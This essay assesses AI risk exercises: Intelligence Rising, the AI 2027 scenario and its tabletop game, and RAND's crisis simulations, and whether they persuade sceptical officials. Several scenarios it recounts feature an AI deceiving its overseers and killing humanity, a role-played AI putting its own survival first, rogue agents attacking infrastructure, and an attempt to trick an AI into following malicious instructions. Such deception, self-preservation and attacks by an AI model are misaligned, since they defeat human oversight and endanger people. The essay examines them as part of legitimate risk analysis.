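The players also tended to know a lot about AI. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. In another 15, more than half were training for such work. In 14 more, at least a couple of players were either working in these fields or training to.

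Someone can know a lot about AI and still doubt that it is dangerous, so some players from the four AI companies and two insurers may well have been sceptics. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report what any player believed beforehand, name the companies, or say whether the players were engineers or executives. Three of the four games at AI companies took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when rapid AI progress would have seemed more far-fetched than it does now.

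The list labels none of the groups as a government body, although officials may have played as members of other groups. In March 2025, Gruetzemacher told the news outlet Axios that he wanted to put the game in front of a Washington audience, especially members of the Trump administration, to help them see that AI development needs some coordination. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* reports that a game takes four to five hours, or about three in an abbreviated form, and that the designers have tried and failed to make it shorter. Our deputy director could just about fit the short version into her free afternoon, but her minister probably couldn't find the time.

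### What the recurring storylines are worth

The facilitators relied mainly on memory to collect their findings. They were supposed to fill in a form after each game, but did so for only 17 of the 43. They also wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the games. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any games, gave each facilitator their own completed forms as a reminder. Each facilitator then listed what they had learned, and Saeri led a discussion in which the three facilitators sorted their points into groups.

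Technology companies in the games almost always raced one another when their research was public. Teams often stole research through cyberattacks. In only a few games did teams agree to slow down or develop transformative AI jointly, and at least one team usually broke the agreement. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader. The facilitators also report that no team delayed deploying transformative AI over imminent safety concerns, although they offered teams this choice in almost every game.

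The designers built several of these patterns into the game, so Axios was wrong to write that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. They say they designed it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The victory conditions reward individual teams, and one US player in the online game complained that everyone could lose but there was no way for everyone to win. When teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may ask each of them privately whether it will comply or defect, which could give a team the idea of defecting.

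The facilitators' rulings had a similar effect. When the US government tried to nationalise a company, the facilitators required extra checks to represent opposition in Congress or the courts. They then reported, as a recurring pattern, that complete nationalisation is acceptable in China but not in the West. That may be true, but the games are not independent evidence for it.

The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality. They wanted players to conclude that progress might be faster than they had thought, and they wanted the political setting to stay familiar. The designers later found the faster timeline surprisingly accurate, which counts in the game's favour. But even an accurate timeline would not show that governments would respond to AI progress as the players did.

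Those players came mainly from the United States and Europe, even when they were playing Chinese leaders. The facilitators observed that China usually acted more responsibly and predictably than the United States. They also doubted that confident portrayals of a country were accurate. The finding may therefore describe only how Western players imagine the Chinese government.

The facilitators' summary of the games is also hard to check. For example, they claim that no team delayed deployment for safety, which is difficult to reconcile with the online game described above, in which China spent years checking its system before deploying it. Perhaps the facilitators did not count this as a delay over an imminent danger, but they published no transcripts that would settle the question.

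Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. They note that the same three people designed the game, ran it and wrote about it, and that their observations are not independent because they regularly compared notes. They would like other teams to develop AI role-plays so that researchers can compare the results. They also describe a common safeguard in war games, the "white cell", one or more people whose explicit role is to rule on players' actions. This can stop players from distrusting the facilitator, which sceptics are particularly likely to do. If our deputy director's cautious policy leads to disaster because the facilitator decided it would, she can easily blame the facilitator and keep her opinion.

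### Why the designers value it anyway

Avin and colleagues think role-play suits AI because the outcome depends on how several powerful organisations respond to one another, which is too complicated for one expert to work out alone. They cite research by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong on predicting decisions in conflicts. Experts and novices both did badly when they only imagined themselves in someone else's place, but people who played the parts and interacted with one another predicted the actual decisions much more accurately. This is the best evidence the designers offer that role-play can teach people something true. The finding may not carry over to a race for transformative AI, where players also have to guess what the technology can do and there are no actual decisions to check their predictions against.

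The designers also cite H. A. DeWeerd's finding that readers tended to reject predictions that did not match their own, which bears on the choice between a text and a game. If that is right, a sceptic can dismiss a written scenario and stop reading, while a player has to spend the afternoon dealing with the scenario's events even if she finds them unlikely.

Richard Cyert, James March and William Starbuck found that people with the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on the role they had to play. Avin and colleagues, who cite the study, take this kind of bias as a reason to have larger and more varied groups. But the study also fits Greenwald's finding that students' opinions moved towards whichever side he assigned them. An official's view after the game may therefore partly depend on which team she joined.

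The debrief after each game offers some protection. The facilitator reveals the game's secret events, and players can record their disagreements with the rulings. The designers say they also stress in every debrief that the timeline assumes fast progress, on which experts disagree. A sceptic can then object to the premise, but only after hours of acting as if it were true.

### Did the players change their minds?

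The early players mostly said they would like to play again, which shows that the game held their attention. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that big changes in belief are possible, which was not obvious to them when they started. In their experience, playing made it normal to discuss transformative AI, a topic that can seem too speculative or controversial at work. They also thought that a concrete path from the present to a very different future often conveyed the speed and scale of change better than an abstract discussion.

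The facilitators formed these impressions during the games and immediately afterwards. They do not say how many players changed their minds, by how much or for how long. Players may also have been polite to the facilitators, who had just spent four hours running the game for them.

They report that players usually arrived fairly confident in their forecasts of AI progress and came to appreciate how uncertain these were. That could raise or lower concern. A sceptic who becomes less certain should think serious harm more likely than before, but a player who arrived convinced of catastrophe should think it less likely.

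The facilitators also noticed that players worried about privacy, disinformation and bias in the first turns, and about catastrophic risks later. They thought this showed that the game broadens players' perspectives. But the most dangerous technologies only become available towards the end, so players would probably have talked about them then whatever they believed.

Players often resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to control the future. The paper discusses this under common misconceptions, but acknowledges that the players may have been judging markets realistically. Organisers trying to raise awareness can easily mistake a reasonable doubt for a lack of imagination.

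The article gives the most detail about how the facilitators' own views changed. They became much more worried that an AI race could lead to war, and more willing to accept China winning such a race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. Each of them had run at least 15 games, so these changes are weak evidence of how one afternoon would affect a sceptic. Learning from a game one has designed is also risky, because seeing its assumptions play out repeatedly can make them more convincing even if they are wrong.

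The facilitators also came to believe that providing information and lobbying are not enough to change how companies and governments handle AI, and that their incentives have to change. If they are right, an AI executive could leave the game convinced of the risks and still make the same decisions. The article does not mention any company or government decision that changed because of a game.

Better evidence about players' beliefs may exist. CSER reports that the team surveys participants before and after the exercise, and says publications based on these surveys will follow shortly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues announced a separate study of the game's influence on players, using surveys and interviews. That study does not seem to have appeared by October 2026. Such a study would have to report sceptics' answers separately to show whether the game persuades them, because most players were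 already interested in AI risk and an overall average could hide a large change among the few sceptics.

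## AI 2027, a scenario written by forecasters, and the exercise built on it

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has features of both expert-written and participatory scenarios. Five people wrote it for others to read, but they drew on many role-play exercises, and they now run an exercise that starts partway through the story.

### Five authors and two endings

The AI Futures Project is a small non-profit that forecasts the future of AI. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on governance at OpenAI for two years before resigning. Industriemagazin's *AI 2027*, an article in an Austrian trade magazine, reports that he refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, though he says refusing could have cost him about $2 million in equity. Kokotajlo and three others decided what happens in the scenario. Eli Lifland ranks first on a forecasting leaderboard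 run by the research organisation RAND, Thomas Larsen had founded an AI safety advocacy group, and Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the scenario in a livelier style.

The forecasters first wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again.

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. AI 2027 measures this speedup with a "progress multiplier", which is 1.5 in early 2026. At that rate, OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would have in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier reaches three by January 2027. Over the following year, the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming people at everything.

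The plot then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, as Industriemagazin summarises it, the United States and China put their rivalry before safety and let superintelligent AI into government, the military and industry. The AI deceives the people running it and kills humanity with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the US government concentrates computing power, brings in outside overseers and in effect forces the leading company to slow down. The AI then mostly benefits people, but a small group of officials and executives controls it. The authors wrote the race ending first and added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

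The authors say on the front page of AI 2027 that about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people informed the scenario. On the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, they report "more than a dozen" exercises with hundreds of people, and hundreds of reviewers. The figures are compatible, since 25 sessions with eight to 14 players, the size the authors now recommend, could have included 200 to 350 people. But the authors did the counting themselves, and they don't say which plot developments came from players. The players supplied material, but the authors kept control of the text, so it is still an expert-written scenario.

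### What the vice president said

In May 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo about his forecast in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Douthat's next podcast guest was Vice President JD Vance. According to Metacast's machine-made transcript, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, Vance told him, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," and added that he had not listened to the podcast. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the same words in *AI #117*, part of his weekly AI news round-up.

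Vance did not name the paper. AI 2027 is by far the most likely candidate, though the Guardian was more cautious. According to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, the Guardian wrote that Vance seemed to be referring to the scenario.

If he did read it, he did not adopt its main forecast. In the same interview, he said he expected a relatively slow pace of change. He compared AI to the cash machine, which he said had left the country with more bank tellers than before, and he thought truck drivers would end up with safer jobs and better pay. Those views are hard to reconcile with a scenario in which AI outperforms people at everything by the end of 2027. His main worry was that teenagers would prefer chatbots to one another. He also worried that AI might destroy cybersecurity and disrupt communications in space, and these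 concerns are closer to the scenario.

Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI. Mowshowitz found this answer much better than he had expected and thought Vance was taking the situation seriously. His view has some support, since Washington usually responds to a new technology by saying America must beat China to it, and Vance did not dismiss a pause outright. But rivalry with China also drives the plot of AI 2027, so a reader could finish it more convinced that America must not slow down. Nobody asked Vance these questions before he read the paper, so we can't tell whether it made him more or less open to a pause.

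His later remarks don't settle the question. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports that he was uneasy about people treating AI as a person and about some of its uses, in contrast to the administration's support for deregulation and data centres. This unease is closer to the worry about chatbots he already had in May 2025 than to anything in AI 2027.

Vance has said publicly that he read Kokotajlo's paper, but nothing he said links it to a decision. The evidence about the scenario's wider audience doesn't show a link to decisions either. In a round-up of reactions to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the authors list interviews with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the legal outlet Lawfare and several technology podcasts, a politically varied audience for a long text about AI. Congressional staffers have also played the exercise built on the scenario.

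In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo ranked being correct first, explaining the ideas to a wide audience second, and reaching specific powerful groups "maybe third", although the project does talk to people in government. One reader doubted that the project influenced anyone with power. Asked what evidence would change his mind, the reader suggested a statement from a politician or an AI company that it was considering the project's recommendations. That is a reasonable test, but it is easier to meet than one that requires a changed decision.

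### An afternoon as a rogue AI

The exercise takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people, and the authors say they have run it more than 30 times. It begins in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The authors chose this moment because it is the last point in the story that feels to them close to a robust prediction. Most sessions end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks always occur, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few sessions have ended in a third world war.

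In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler describes one session with about a dozen players. Two played the US president and his chief of staff, one represented everybody working on AI safety, and Adler played the AI. Each half-hour round represented a few months. A facilitator from the AI 2027 project guided the growth of the AI's abilities, which followed the pace set in the scenario.

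Adler's first task was to roll dice that determined the AI's values. A lucky roll could have given it values much like ours. He rolled badly, and his character, though not evil, would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if it had to choose. He points out that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would be. A session may therefore make a hostile AI look easier to beat than it would be, though players can also imagine abilities that no AI will have.

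Adler says in his title that the session changed how he thinks about AI risk. He writes that the role gave him an interesting perspective on trying to succeed as a misaligned AI, one that pursues values different from ours. Someone can gain that perspective without coming to think catastrophe is more likely.

He would be a poor test case anyway, because he already believed that nobody knows how to make AI systems behave as we want, and he had reviewed the text of AI 2027 before publication. The exercise added detail to a danger he already accepted. Our deputy director would first have to accept the danger, and the exercise gives her no chance to dispute it, because the superhuman AI programmer exists before anyone takes a turn. The dice leave open whether the AI turns out hostile, but the exercise assumes that such an AI is coming soon. Players of Intelligence Rising, by contrast, start before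 the most dangerous technologies exist.

AI 2027 reports that many participants found the exercise helpful, but it gives no figures on what they believed before or after. A congressional staffer who thought AI risk was hype would be a much better test of whether the exercise persuades.

Role-plays informed the AI 2027 story, and players in the exercise now start from that story. As with Intelligence Rising, an arms race in a session is therefore little evidence about a real one.

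### What the critics object to

Manuel, who shared the scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended sending it especially to sceptics. Sceptics have mostly objected to its modelling, its single detailed storyline and its lack of peer review.

For 2025 and 2026, the authors mainly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, the forecast depends heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research, and their starting estimate of that speed-up was too high. In replies to readers, the AI Futures Project explained that METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, had not yet published its study finding that AI tools slowed programmers down. By the end of 2025, the authors thought the actual speed-up was about what they had believed it was at the start of that year, though they said that the data were poor and their own uncertainty was large.

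Other critics think the model leaves out the physical world. A hardware engineer argued on the project's blog that robots and chip factories improve one prototype and one batch at a time, however clever the software becomes. Antena 3, citing the Guardian, quotes AI risk specialist Malcolm Murray as saying that real-world inertia would delay any complete transformation of society.

The authors' main answer is in the scenario itself, where they warn that their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026. They thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower than described, so a year's worth of events could take as little as ten weeks or as long as five years. This is a fair defence, but such wide uncertainty makes the month-by-month plot less useful to an official who has to plan.

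Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of claims that human-level AI is near, called the scenario a work of fiction. Its authors reply that they described one of many possible futures, and made it concrete so that people could later check who was right. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander complained that many readers had missed the research supplements on computing power, timelines, the speed of takeoff, AI goals and security. He thought the supplements turned a cool story into a serious contribution. An official with little time is likely to read only the story, and added detail can make a story feel more likely even though each extra detail makes it less likely.

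The authors themselves also gave readers reason to take the story for a forecast. They open the front page of AI 2027 with a prediction and state there that their goal is predictive accuracy. In 2026 they wrote that they had "predicted" in AI 2027 that the race to build superhuman AI would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

Bets give a better idea of how confident the authors were. Jan Kulveit bet them that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than a scenario Kokotajlo had written in 2021. He gets $100 if he is right and pays $800 if he is wrong, so the authors needed only about an 11% chance of winning to break even. They also accepted an even $100 bet that AI would reach their superhuman-programmer milestone by the end of 2028, which makes sense only if they thought the chance was at least 50%.

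A reader of the project's blog summarised the dispute over peer review. The economist Tyler Cowen thought the authors should have submitted the work to a journal, while Mowshowitz thought the public argument about it was the peer review. The reader worried that intelligent outsiders had no obvious way to tell which institutions or critics to trust. Kokotajlo answered that prestige was not his strength, and that famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio already said the risks were real. The group offers $100 to anyone who finds an error, at least $250 to anyone who changes its mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good rival scenario.

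Public criticism of this kind can find more mistakes than two anonymous referees would, but it is less useful to our deputy director, who can't cite it to her minister as a sign of quality. The long list of reviewers doesn't solve her problem either, because it includes Marcus. He is one of the few doubters known to have commented on the text, and doing so did not persuade him that powerful AI will come as soon as the authors expect.

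### The year in the title

When the authors published the scenario, they thought AGI was more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other year. But 2027 was not their median, the date by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. Kokotajlo later said his median at the time was 2028, and recalled Lifland's as 2030 or 2032.

A forecaster's most likely year for AGI can be well before her median year. Suppose she gives a 10% chance that AGI arrives before 2027, 20% that it arrives in 2027, 15% in 2028, and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later decades. Her most likely year is 2027 and her median is 2029, and she thinks there is a 70% chance that AGI comes after 2027.

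Few readers will work this out from the title. The authors added a note to the front page in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings, but some persisted. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) still called 2027 the "prophesied" moment. When the authors revised their forecasts, Antena 3 ran a headline that translates roughly as "The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon". One sceptical reader told Kokotajlo that the number had become his claim to fame, for better or worse.

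The date probably helped the scenario get attention, since a risk two years away is harder to ignore than one "in the coming decades". Its authors thought 2027 would more likely than not pass without superhuman AI, but if it does, a sceptical official can still reasonably say that the best-known warning was wrong. She may then discount the next warning too, partly because of the title, even though the risk could still be real.

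### How the forecast has held up

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario's predictions for 2025 (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). They estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The 65% depends on how they averaged. Treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they thought this was a worse indicator. In July 2026 they added that newer data pointed to "more like 75%".

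In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that this takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 at 65% of the scenario's pace, and from roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028 at 75%. They expected the real dates to be later than these calculations suggest, because they thought computing power and the number of human researchers would grow more slowly.

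Their full forecasts have changed more than this. The update that the Guardian covered in January 2026 put AI that can program autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Observer reported in April that the authors now expected AGI between 2029 and 2032. These dates are all later than 2027, but they refer to different milestones and don't form a single series.

The authors graded their own work, which should make readers a little wary, but they published an unflattering number and admitted specific mistakes. For example, they had imagined OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, and by early 2026 they estimated that the leading American company was at most two months ahead. An official could fairly conclude that the authors got the speed wrong but described the direction well. Nobody seems to have measured whether sceptics conclude this or just remember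 a missed date.

### Writing a policy out as a story

The group also uses scenarios to test policies, a method it calls "scenario scrutiny". The person proposing a policy writes out, step by step, what would happen if governments adopted it, and looks for places where somebody would have to behave implausibly.

If our deputy director favours compulsory testing of new AI models, she would have to describe the week in which a leading company's model fails the test, the company warns that a Chinese rival is about to release something better, and the finance ministry asks about jobs. If the policy works only when her minister ignores both the company and the finance ministry, she has found a weakness that a list of recommendations could easily have hidden.

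As a rule of thumb, Kokotajlo counts it against a plan if it works only when a major actor behaves significantly against its own incentives. The plan may still be acceptable if the author can argue that the actor really will behave that way. A reader objected that leaders such as Donald Trump don't follow incentives. Kokotajlo agreed that the world is not that orderly but still thought the check worth making. Another reader wanted authors to spell out who has the authority to pause, verify or enforce anything, since they can assume that someone does without saying so.

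The method might have revealed that the Intelligence Rising treaty did not bind companies nobody was playing, but a lone author can forget those companies as easily as the players did.

The AI Futures Project applied the method to its own ideas in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 and subtitled "Plan A". In their announcement, also called *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Supplements cover how to detect secret AI projects and verify that countries keep to the agreement.

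The new plan is very different from the hopeful ending of AI 2027, in which a few Americans end up controlling superintelligence. The authors had not recommended that ending, so the plan is not quite a change of policy. They also ran exercises and talked to policymakers, security experts and people at AI companies, so the plan can't be credited to writing the story alone.

Plan A does not fully pass Kokotajlo's own check. Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that every other country in the story follows its interests, even when that means trying to thwart the United States, while America makes only good choices. That is a big assumption about the country with the most influence over the outcome. Alexander defends the plan as a minimum standard that people can use to judge whether a politician's proposal would lead to an equally good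 outcome.

That might work on an official who already takes the risk seriously but has no plan. A sceptic has less reason to read the story, because it starts from much the same timeline as AI 2027, with the world already heading for a badly controlled explosion in AI abilities.

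## RAND's crisis exercises and the officials who played them

The research organisation RAND stops its AI exercises when something has gone badly wrong and a government has to decide what to do that week. This is much earlier than the exercise built on AI 2027, which usually ends with superintelligence. Officials from the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France have played RAND's exercises, so they come closer than Intelligence Rising to the audience organisers most want to reach.

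### From the day after to the day before

RAND calls the method "Day After". *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) applied it to the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War, long before RAND used it for AI.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the American AI version, which takes two hours and requires no preparation. Ten to 16 people usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president on security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The players ask questions, discuss options that their fictional staff have drawn up, and recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn, the crisis has changed, usually for the worse, and they repeat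 the same steps. The facilitator then asks them how their first response looks in hindsight.

In some sessions the players also "backcast", returning to the present to ask what the government could have done to prevent the crisis or limit the damage. Suppose our deputy director says in the second turn that she needs a list of hospitals with vulnerable computer systems. When she backcasts, she has to say which office should have compiled that list, and she may realise it was her own office.

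The experts write both turns in advance, so the players' recommendations do not change the main events. This makes the exercise less participatory than Intelligence Rising, where rival teams and dice rolls can ruin a player's plan. It also means a sceptical player can't complain that the facilitator made her policy fail, because nobody rules on whether it worked.

### FlowGPT and three European cabinets

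RAND Europe developed its exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., July 2026) reports on three sessions, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet.

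The cabinet must respond to large-scale cyberattacks by criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer has public backing and money from the cabinet's own government. In the first turn, the ministers have some leverage over the developer. That leverage is of little use in the second turn, when they face an equally capable competing model that has few safeguards and is "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download and run it.

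The officials spent part of the session debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem that had grown. They also had to decide how hard to press the developer. Acting against it meant admitting that the government had failed to oversee a company it had promoted, and accepting the political and economic consequences. They could not test FlowGPT themselves, so they depended on the developer's voluntary and possibly biased account of the risks. They found it difficult to choose whether to share intelligence about the attacks with a few trusted allies or more widely, perhaps even with adversaries.

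These discussions produced a list of things to prepare. The officials wanted governments to agree in advance on when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, and to review how exposed their infrastructure is to AI-enabled attacks. They also wanted independent experts who could evaluate AI models, international arrangements that could start working quickly, and better information from developers, which governments could demand in return for funding and contracts. They found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings or silence.

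Most of this list would appeal to an official who thinks fears about AI are exaggerated, and nothing on it would limit how capable AI models may become. A review of cyberdefences is also useful against human hackers, and a minister who doubts that AI will ever escape human control can still worry about criminals using it.

The organisers had also built some of the lessons into the story. They wrote a scenario in which the government couldn't check the developer's claims, and the officials concluded that governments need to be able to check them. One of the organisers, the UK AI Security Institute, already does such checks for the British government. The conclusion may well be right, but the officials didn't reach it independently of the organisers.

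### Who played the American games

Robot Insurgency is the American scenario closest to the classic fear about AI. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack without human control. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories, but they do not communicate and their goals are unknown.

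RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Smith and colleagues list 50 participants across the four sessions, 17 of them current or former US officials and 33 of them analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the 17 officials played in the fourth session. The third session had one official and 11 analysts, nine of whom were junior.

The officials were not a random sample either. RAND first looked for people whose current or most recent government office dealt with AI policy, then for people from agencies that advanced AI might affect. It also invited policymakers who had shown an interest in AI, and people recommended by other invitees or its own experts. People interested in AI may still doubt its dangers, and RAND deliberately included some people without technical knowledge. But officials who consider the whole subject a distraction were probably rare.

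Other American reports in the series, also titled *Infinite Potential*, cover very different crises. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on an exercise about a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. RAND's report on "societal warfare" describes an exercise in which China uses propaganda to exploit Americans' anger about AI, then attacks US AI infrastructure. RAND's report on economic and societal impacts covers the loss of jobs to AI and the growing power of AI companies.

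| Scenario | Games | Period | Who played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Two months from spring 2025 | 17 current or former officials, 33 analysts |
| Viral Uplift (the pandemic) | 10 | Not given in the summary | 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 | Former federal officials, law students, academics, RAND researchers |
| Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Former officials, business and civil-society leaders, AI policy experts, think-tank researchers |

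The games on rogue agents, societal warfare and economic disruption all lasted two hours. RAND mentions former officials but no serving ones for the societal warfare and economic disruption games, so the European sessions, which had 45 to 60 senior policymakers, are better evidence of how people in power respond.

RAND has also published a report on 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026, with five scenarios. These include Remote Control, scenarios about energy in Europe and on the Korean peninsula, and Business and Civil Society, which is also in the table. Some games may therefore appear in both reports, so adding 26 to 26 could overstate the total. On its page *"Day After" AGI Games*, RAND claims to have run "hundreds of immersive simulations" altogether.

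### What the note-takers wrote down

During a session, a note-taker records what the players discuss, what they wish they had and which plans they think the government needs. RAND analysts then compare the notes across sessions. Smith and colleagues report no survey before or after the Robot Insurgency games, no follow-up to see what the players retained, and no resulting government decision.

The other reports seem to rest on similar material. RAND says that note-takers used a standard template in the societal and economic games, and that for the economic games an internal AI tool combined the notes before researchers checked the result. Shamir and colleagues' summary of the European exercises contains issues and priorities but no measure of what officials believed.

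Even the lists of what players wanted may partly reflect the analysts' conclusions, because Smith and colleagues had their note-takers record needs that the discussion implied as well as those that players stated. If the players argued about who was behind the attack, an analyst could reasonably write down that the government needs a faster way to identify attackers, even if no player said so. The report often notes whether a topic came up in one, two or all four sessions, which is helpful, though a topic can come up because one talkative player raised it.

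A sceptic may also question the funding. Donors to the RAND centre that runs the American games include Open Philanthropy, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, all of whom have long funded work on the dangers of AI. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. That assurance is better than none, but it may not satisfy an official who already suspects that the exercise is a campaign.

RAND's aim was to help governments prepare, and the lack of surveys matters less for that purpose. Smith and colleagues argue that American policy on AGI will probably develop in response to crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for much legislation in advance. If so, it is useful to learn now what officials would look for in a crisis and not find. Rich Girven describes the series as a source of structured feedback in a field that is still largely speculative.

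RAND could nevertheless learn a lot about persuasion with little extra effort. If it has run at least 200 games with at least ten players each, it has had some 2,000 chances to ask a player, before and after the session, how likely she thought such a crisis was. It could also randomly assign the officials on its list to play in spring or autumn, then ask all of them the same questions in summer. Those who had not yet played would be the comparison group.

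Smith and colleagues plan some variation in future sessions. Players may be able to identify the attacker quickly, or may find that the country's infrastructure is better protected. Comparing those sessions with the first four could show which preparations help players most, but not whether the players had come to expect such an attack.

### Preparing for a crisis one does not expect

An official can leave an exercise with a new plan but the same opinion of AI risk. The facilitator asks her what the government should do if AI agents attack, and she can plan a good response without deciding whether they ever will, or even while thinking an attack very unlikely.

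Suppose our deputy director gives a 1% chance that criminals will use AI to cause a national crisis in the next five years. Before the session, she assumed existing emergency procedures would cope. During it, she watches her colleagues spend half an hour arguing about who is in charge. She now thinks a proper €2 million plan would save €1 billion in such a crisis. Its expected benefit is 1% of €1 billion, or €10 million, so she supports it. The session changed her estimate of how badly the government would do without a plan, but she still puts the probability of the crisis at 1%.

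The players of Robot Insurgency looked for "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever had attacked. Their suggestions included stronger cyberdefences for critical infrastructure and plans for dealing with dangerous robots and drones. The exercise can build support for such measures without first changing what players believe about AI risk. This is an advantage with sceptics, who may find it easier to admit that their ministry is unprepared than that they were wrong about AI.

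Expensive measures are justified only if a crisis is more likely. Suppose that delaying new AI models until they pass a safety test would cost the economy €200 million and save the same €1 billion in a crisis. The deputy director should support the delay only if she thinks the crisis has at least a 20% chance of happening. If she puts the chance at 1% after the exercise, the exercise has given her no reason to support the delay, however convincing she found the second turn.

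The session might also change her estimate of how likely the crisis is. She might find it more likely because she can now picture it, or because a colleague from the intelligence services took it seriously. She might instead decide that AI agents taking over factories within a week is far-fetched, and play along out of politeness. A reader of RAND's notes can't tell which of these reactions she had.

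In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, the players did not yet know who had attacked, and all four groups discussed whether it was China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else. If the facilitator had asked each player to write down a probability for every suspect, the answers would have shown how many considered a rogue AI a serious possibility before the expert told them one was responsible. Like the conditional estimates in the AI forecasting workshop, these probabilities would not measure the overall risk, but they would distinguish players who found the premise plausible from those who accepted it only for the exercise.

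Whom the players blamed also determined most of what they wanted to do. If China had attacked, they thought the United States should treat it as an act of war and prepare to forestall a Chinese move on Taiwan. If a rogue AI had attacked, they wanted to work with China as quickly as possible to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. The players recognised that the country could hardly do both. All four groups thought a private channel to Beijing, set up before any crisis began, would help the two countries work together against a rogue AI. Whoever writes the second turn therefore strongly influences whether the session ends with a case for cooperation or for confrontation.

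### Congress plays against China

On 21 July 2026, members and staff of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China played a war game in which China was the attacker. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, hosted it, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*. The Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) describes the event as bipartisan and closed-door. The committee on China had already played a Taiwan war game in 2023.

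The scenario begins in summer 2027 with a huge Chinese military exercise that in effect cuts off Taiwan. Suspected Chinese hackers then attack American ports, railways and airports that the armed forces would need. The lawmakers, playing officials and advisers, had to choose which networks to defend first, how closely to work with the companies that run them, and whether moving forces towards Taiwan would deter China or make things worse. The organisers simulated the attacks with an AI agent they had trained on public documents about American and Chinese cyber strategy. The story also included AI, in a disinformation campaign and in an attempt to trick an AI system into following malicious instructions.

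SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* points out that US intelligence agencies do not think China is planning to invade Taiwan in 2027. Governments should prepare for some unlikely events, so this is no objection to the game. But the lawmakers were working out how to respond to a crisis without anyone having to show them that it was likely.

Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chair of the Homeland Security Committee, led the members' side of the exercise. In the committee's full statement, carried by the press-release service EIN Presswire, he said it was the moment to "gain a decisive American lead in the AI race" and to use AI to defend the country's systems. He thought the risks of falling behind were far too great.

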